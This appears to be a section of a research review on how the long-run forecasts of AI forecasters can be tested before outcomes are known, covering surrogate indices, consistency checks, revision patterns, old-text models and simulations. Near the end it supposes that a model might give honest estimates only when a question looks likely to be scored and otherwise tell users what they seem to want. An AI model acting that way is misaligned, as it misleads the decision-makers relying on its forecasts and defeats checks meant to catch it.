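Lundberg and colleagues expect most life outcomes to remain hard to predict from surveys, however good the models become. No survey of a nine-year-old can record a death in the family that happens three years later. The similar errors made by 160 teams and the modest results with 4 million Dutch people fit this view.

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) reply that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to the information used to predict it. A father's death may look like chance in a survey, but his medical records might have shown a high risk. Researchers can't know what data or methods will exist in the future, so they can't know how close today's models are to the limit of what can be predicted. The better results from the Dutch survey support this view because they suggest that the register models lacked information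 that researchers could collect.

As Yan and Rahal argue, a failed prediction doesn't prove that an outcome is unpredictable. But their argument also lets people blame any failure on missing data, so it gives no reason to expect that a particular forecast will improve. A government deciding about class sizes in 2027 needs a forecast that is accurate with the data available that year.

Experiments can narrow the disagreement. Researchers can train the same model on data from 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million people, using the same variables each time. If the error stops falling, adding more people won't help, though a different model still might. They can then add new variables, such as medical records or people's stated plans, and see whether the error falls again.

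Comparing forecasts made over different horizons can also help identify the source of error. If data from age 14 predict grades at 15 far better than any data from age nine do, much of the error in the earlier forecast probably comes from events between those ages. Some of those events may be predictable, so even this test can't establish a permanent limit on accuracy.

Researchers can't run the first of these experiments on countries because there are too few countries. They can still separate outcomes that are largely settled in advance from those that aren't. *Using AI to model future societal instability* points out that the size of older age groups is easier to predict than GDP. Nearly everyone who will turn 65 in the US in 2046 is already 45, but the economy of 2046 depends on decisions and inventions still to come. Similarly, researchers can easily forecast how many pupils the class-size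 reform will affect, but not how it will affect their earnings.

Tetlock and colleagues complain that both optimists and sceptics about long-range forecasting can explain away almost any result. Optimists can blame failures on forecasters' lack of training, and sceptics can attribute successes to luck or easy questions. They propose that the two sides design studies together and commit in advance to how much each possible result would change their minds.

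## What can be tested before a long-run outcome is known?

A government that cuts class sizes for ten-year-olds in 2027 will have those pupils' test scores by 2029, but it will have to wait another 18 years to learn what they earn in 2047. Researchers can use early results like these to check a long-run forecast. They can also test the AI forecaster for contradictions, or try similar systems on historical events or simulated worlds. Each method replaces the missing outcome with something available sooner, and depends on an assumption about how well the replacement represents that outcome.

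### Predicting earnings from test scores

The best developed of these methods is the surrogate index, which predicts a long-run outcome from short-run measurements. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses class size as one of its examples. The method needs two data sets. One comes from an experiment and records which pupils had smaller classes and how they scored on later tests. The other is older and records the test scores and adult earnings of people outside the experiment.

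The researchers first use the older data to work out what people with given test scores went on to earn. They apply that rule to every pupil in the experiment, then compare the average predicted earnings of pupils in small and large classes. If the rule is a straight line, the predicted effect is

(effect on maths × earnings per maths point) + (effect on reading × earnings per reading point).

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 3, and in the older data each extra maths point is associated with an extra $200 a year and each extra reading point with an extra $100. The predicted gain is then $1,100 a year, just above the $1,000 in the AI forecaster's question.

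This is correct only if smaller classes affect earnings entirely through the measured scores. Athey and colleagues point out that class size may also change non-cognitive skills, which standardised tests don't fully capture. If smaller classes made pupils more persistent and this raised their earnings by another $600 a year, the true gain would be $1,700, but the index would still give $1,100. Researchers couldn't detect the mistake from the two data sets, because neither contains both class size and earnings for the same people.

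The older data can also overstate what a test point is worth. Parents who help with homework may later help their children find good jobs, so children with high scores would earn more even if the scores themselves made no difference. If such help accounted for half of both the $200 and the $100, the true gain through test scores would be $550.

A hidden common cause can even reverse the direction of the prediction. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a change to a streaming service that greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers and slightly reduces it among those likely to cancel. Higher total viewing normally goes with fewer cancellations, but in this case both rise.

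The method also assumes that the link between scores and earnings is the same in both sets of data. The World Bank's blog Development Impact gives the example of using Mexican social security records to predict the long-run effect of job training in Guatemala. A 20-year forecast has this problem even within one country. People whose earnings at 30 were known in 2027 were ten in 2007 or earlier, so the index assumes that a test point will be worth as much in 2047 as it was for them.

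### How well the surrogate index has worked

Researchers test the method on an old experiment with known long-run results by hiding those results and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with a job training programme in California. They hid the later outcomes for Riverside and built an index from three other places in the state. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. A direct estimate would need about 2.4 times as many participants to be that precise.

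The test conditions were favourable because all four places ran the same programme in the same state. The researchers also learned that six quarters were enough by comparing the index with the true result, which nobody could do for a new programme. They propose a library of indices that have already matched long-run results, so that a new job training programme could use an index that worked for earlier programmes.

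*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the index on nine randomised trials in developing countries, including cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, with outcomes five to 20 years later. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. If earnings have a standard deviation of $30,000, that error is $1,500 a year, more than the whole effect in the class-size question.

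Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is sensible on average across many programmes but unsafe for any single one, because a hidden common cause can push the estimate too high. They also found no sign that the index was less biased when it predicted outcomes better in the older data, so a good fit to those data gives little reassurance about bias.

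An index can also be good enough for choosing between actions even when its estimates are imprecise. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used one to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. In the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, the discount cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks. The researchers predicted long-run revenue from what each subscriber paid and read in the first six months, and used these predictions to choose whom to target. They then compared this choice with one based on actual revenue over 18 months.

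The two ways of choosing did about equally well, and the index did better than maximising short-run revenue. Yang and colleagues say they can rule out large losses from relying on the index. But six months is a third of 18 months, and waiting for a third of a 20-year horizon would take nearly seven years.

### Lessons from online experiments

Large online platforms have far more experience with this problem than governments do, because many run over 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. They thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In one analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, 95% would have led to the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months.

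The exceptions tend to involve quality. Facebook switched off some of its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.

An effect can also change a lot in size while keeping the same direction. The effect of a Pinterest feature on the number of daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, some effects of extra advertising were more than twice as large after one year as after two months. Several statistical methods that relied on non-experimental data gave wrong estimates of Pandora's long-run effects over 21 months, sometimes with the wrong sign.

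A measure can also stop working once people try to improve it. One expert reported that users who were active after seven days were often still active after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on day seven, which would raise activity that day without doing much for activity on day 60. Schools could similarly drill pupils on test questions, raising scores without doing much for later outcomes. A related risk is that an AI forecaster trained to predict the surrogate index would also learn the index's errors.

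Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a surrogate index can't be validated without at least some long experiments, and warn that an index learned from one kind of change can be very misleading for another. Their evidence is partly the opinion of people who work for the platforms, and the longest experiments they describe lasted about two years. This evidence supports using early results to judge a familiar kind of policy, but gives little basis for judging a new policy over 20 years.

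### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks need no outcome at all. If a forecaster gives event A a 50% chance, and gives B a 60% chance if A happens, the chance of both must be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the forecaster says 40%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) sets out a series of such rules, including these:

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
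|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 70% that earnings rise by at least $1,000, 40% that they don't |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 70% for a rise of at least $1,000, 65% for at least $500 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 50% for A, 40% for B, 80% for either, 20% for both |

A program can generate thousands of these consistency checks for questions about 2047 and run them in an afternoon. The study also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, as measured by Brier scores on resolved questions. More capable models may be better at both, so making a forecaster more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

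Making forecasts consistent seems to have only a small direct benefit. If a model gives 70% to an event and 40% to its opposite, changing the forecasts to 65% and 35% makes them consistent and improves the pair's average Brier score by 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. If the event's true chance is 10%, the corrected forecast of 65% is still far too high. A forecaster that gave 90% to a rise in earnings and 10% to no rise would pass the negation check but could be just as wrong.

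Consistency checks are therefore good at exposing careless forecasters, but passing them is weak evidence that a forecaster is reliable. They are also easy to satisfy artificially, because a developer can have a program calculate the third number from the other two, which removes the contradictions without adding any knowledge about the world.

### Predictable revisions

Another test looks at how forecasts change. If a forecaster starts at 70% and already expects to end up at 80% after more thought, it should say 80% now. Good forecasts still move, but nobody should be able to predict the direction from the starting point. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure by fitting the line

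revision = constant + M × first forecast.

If M is zero, the first forecast doesn't predict the revision. If M is positive, high forecasts tend to rise further, and low ones tend to fall further or rise less.

He and colleagues tested six language models on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, using three sets of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in all 18 combinations of model and instructions, and statistically significant in 15. It averaged 0.037, which means the gap between a forecast that began at 80% and one that began at 20% grew by about two percentage points at each step. Across these questions and others about moral opinions and the acceptance of scientific papers, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 values of M differed significantly from zero.

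Combinations with M further from zero also had worse Brier scores. Step-by-step forecasts scored slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, when M was near zero, and slightly worse when M was around 0.04. The models could not search for new evidence, and all are now several generations old.

A positive M proves that the first and last forecasts can't both be right, but it doesn't identify the wrong one. He et al. interpret it as a model becoming entrenched in its first opinion. But if the first forecasts were too close to 50%, as Alur et al. found with OpenAI's o3, moving them further from 50% would improve them. A forecaster that never changed its forecast would have an M of zero.

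The test could be useful for long-run forecasts because forecasts can be revised long before their outcomes are known. Starting in 2027, a developer could ask a model every year to forecast the outcomes of many fairly unrelated policies in 2047, and look for a pattern in the revisions by the early 2030s.

### Models that know only the past

A 20-year forecast from 2006 could be scored today if the AI making it knew nothing about later events. The easiest way to attempt this is to tell a current model to ignore everything it knows about events after 2006. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because it would make nearly all of recorded history available for testing. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. A model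 told that it is 2018 might avoid mentioning Covid-19 but still forecast unusually low airline profits for 2020.

The alternative is to train a new model only on old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913, mostly from digitised library books. The largest such model, talkie, came out in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, names its makers as Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. Luo and colleagues compared several of these models with a small modern one on easy school science questions, where guessing gets about 25% right:

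| Model | Text ends | Weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

Some of the gap may come from science and vocabulary that are newer than the old texts. Even so, these models are much weaker than any current AI forecaster, so a poor 20-year forecast from one of them might reflect only that weakness.

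Later information also gets into these models, despite great efforts to keep it out. Luo and colleagues report that talkie correctly identifies the US president in 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Teaching a model to answer questions can also introduce later information, because developers usually use examples written by modern people or models. Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in their examples to words from the old documents, apart from common function words. But Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people then checked them for modern knowledge.

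Models with more recent cutoffs are better suited to policy questions. Other researchers have trained families of these models with a cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, the largest model having 4 billion weights. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents models of this kind and describes its results as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. A model whose training data ends in 2004 could forecast the earnings of pupils in 2024, and a developer could score the forecast immediately.

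None of these teams appears to have published scored 20-year probability forecasts yet. The talkie team has measured how surprising short descriptions of later events are to its model. *Introducing talkie* reports that the surprise increases after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This is some evidence that the cutoff mostly works. The measurement doesn't test forecasting skill, but the team plans to study how that skill declines as the forecast horizon lengthens.

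Even with a perfect old-text model, the people writing the questions would know what turned out to matter, as in other backtests. There is also only one history, so every forecast from 2004 to 2024 spans the same financial crisis and pandemic.

### Simulated worlds

A simulation can run the same history many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used a city-management game, a game about rival civilisations and a model of an epidemic. They ran each world to a set point, described it in a written report and asked 24 language models what would happen next. Then they replayed the world 1,000 times from that point with different random events. If a city had a major fire in 30 of the 1,000 replays, the true probability of a major fire was 3%.

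Simulation removes most of the luck from scoring, because researchers can compare each forecast with the true probability instead of with a single outcome. They can also replay the same epidemic with and without a vaccination campaign and measure the campaign's effect, which is impossible for a real policy.

In the city game, the models overestimated rare events. They gave average forecasts of 5% to 30%, depending on the model, to events with an average probability of 1.5%. In the civilisation game, no model beat a simple base rate from other games on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. In the epidemics without vaccination, just seven of the 24 models beat a textbook calculation based only on the report.

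The models were better at judging the direction of an effect than its size. When Lee and colleagues revealed a fact that should have changed a forecast noticeably, the models moved the forecast in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged the size of the change so often that their average score didn't improve. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a separate test of 11 models in the same civilisation game, also found that most could predict the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance but estimated its size poorly. A forecaster with this weakness could correctly predict that smaller classes raise earnings but give no useful forecast of whether the gain exceeds $1,000.

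The models underestimated how far things could grow, both in the simulations and in real data. Lee and colleagues asked the models for a number that the outcome had only a 25% chance of exceeding. In the civilisation game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded that number 56% of the time. In US measles records from 1928 to 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded it 82% of the time.

Scores in the simulated worlds correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus' FutureEval leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Most of the agreement may be because more capable models do better at everything. Adjusted for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. The models also ran with little reasoning and saw only part of each world's state, so some of their errors may have been unavoidable.

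Testing forecasters in a simulation assumes that the simulated world resembles the real one in the ways that matter, and the test can mislead if it doesn't. A disease model contains the main causes of an epidemic, but no simulation is known to contain the main causes of a country's earnings over 20 years. A forecaster could do well in a simulation of those earnings by learning rules that the simulation's programmers made up.

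### Does short-run accuracy carry over?

The remaining substitute is the forecaster's own short-run record. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out how useful such a record is in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some questions would resolve within a few years, while others ran to 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

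The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four AI measures, and experts gave it 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

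People's accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks. The most accurate forecasters disagreed among themselves about the dangers of the coming century, much as the least accurate did, so we couldn't use their short-run accuracy to decide which side to believe.

This does not show that short-run skill is useless over long horizons, because nobody knows yet whose long-run views are right. The participants were also similarly accurate, and 38 questions are too few to measure small differences in skill well, so a modest correlation would be hard to detect. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030 and will at least allow a comparison between horizons of about three and eight years.

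Some skill at short-run forecasting should carry over to long-run forecasting, because looking up base rates, reading evidence carefully and avoiding overconfidence should help at any horizon. Many long-run outcomes also depend on earlier steps that can be checked. Smaller classes can't raise earnings in 2047 if the government never hires the teachers, and a forecaster that is usually wrong about such steps deserves little trust about the result. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, the specialists in nuclear proliferation beat a base rate over horizons of up to 25 years, although only three countries changed status.

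The habit of assuming that little will change can do almost no harm to one-year forecasts but cause large errors over 20 years. Suppose a type of upheaval has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a forecaster estimates 0.5%. On one-year questions, this worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.0002, and it would take several hundred such questions to notice the fault. Over 20 years, the true chance is 33% and the forecaster gives just under 10%, which worsens the expected score by 0.056. Assuming little change works well on most tournament questions, so a forecaster selected for its tournament record will probably have learned to do it.

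A developer who trains a model on outcomes can reward only forecasts that resolve during training, so the training doesn't directly correct the model's forecasts about 2047. A model might give its best estimate when a question looks likely to be scored and otherwise give a different answer, such as the one its user seems to want. No published test shows a current AI forecaster doing this, but a good short-run record can't rule it out, because a model that always gave its best estimate would have the same record.

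Consistency checks offer some protection against bad long-run forecasts, because they compare forecasts that won't be scored with ones that will. If a system gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2028, it can't consistently give the same event a 20% chance of happening by 2047. This check constrains the long-run forecast only loosely, since any probability from 30% to 100% would pass.

Researchers could test more directly whether training on short-run outcomes improves long-run forecasts. They could take a model whose training text ends in 2004, train it on the outcomes of 2005 and 2006, and see whether its forecasts for 2024 improve. In a simulated world, they could reward a model only for forecasts ten turns ahead, then score its forecasts 150 turns ahead, and repeat the test in as many new worlds as they need. Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters in simulations but note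 that nobody has tested whether the improvement carries over to real events.
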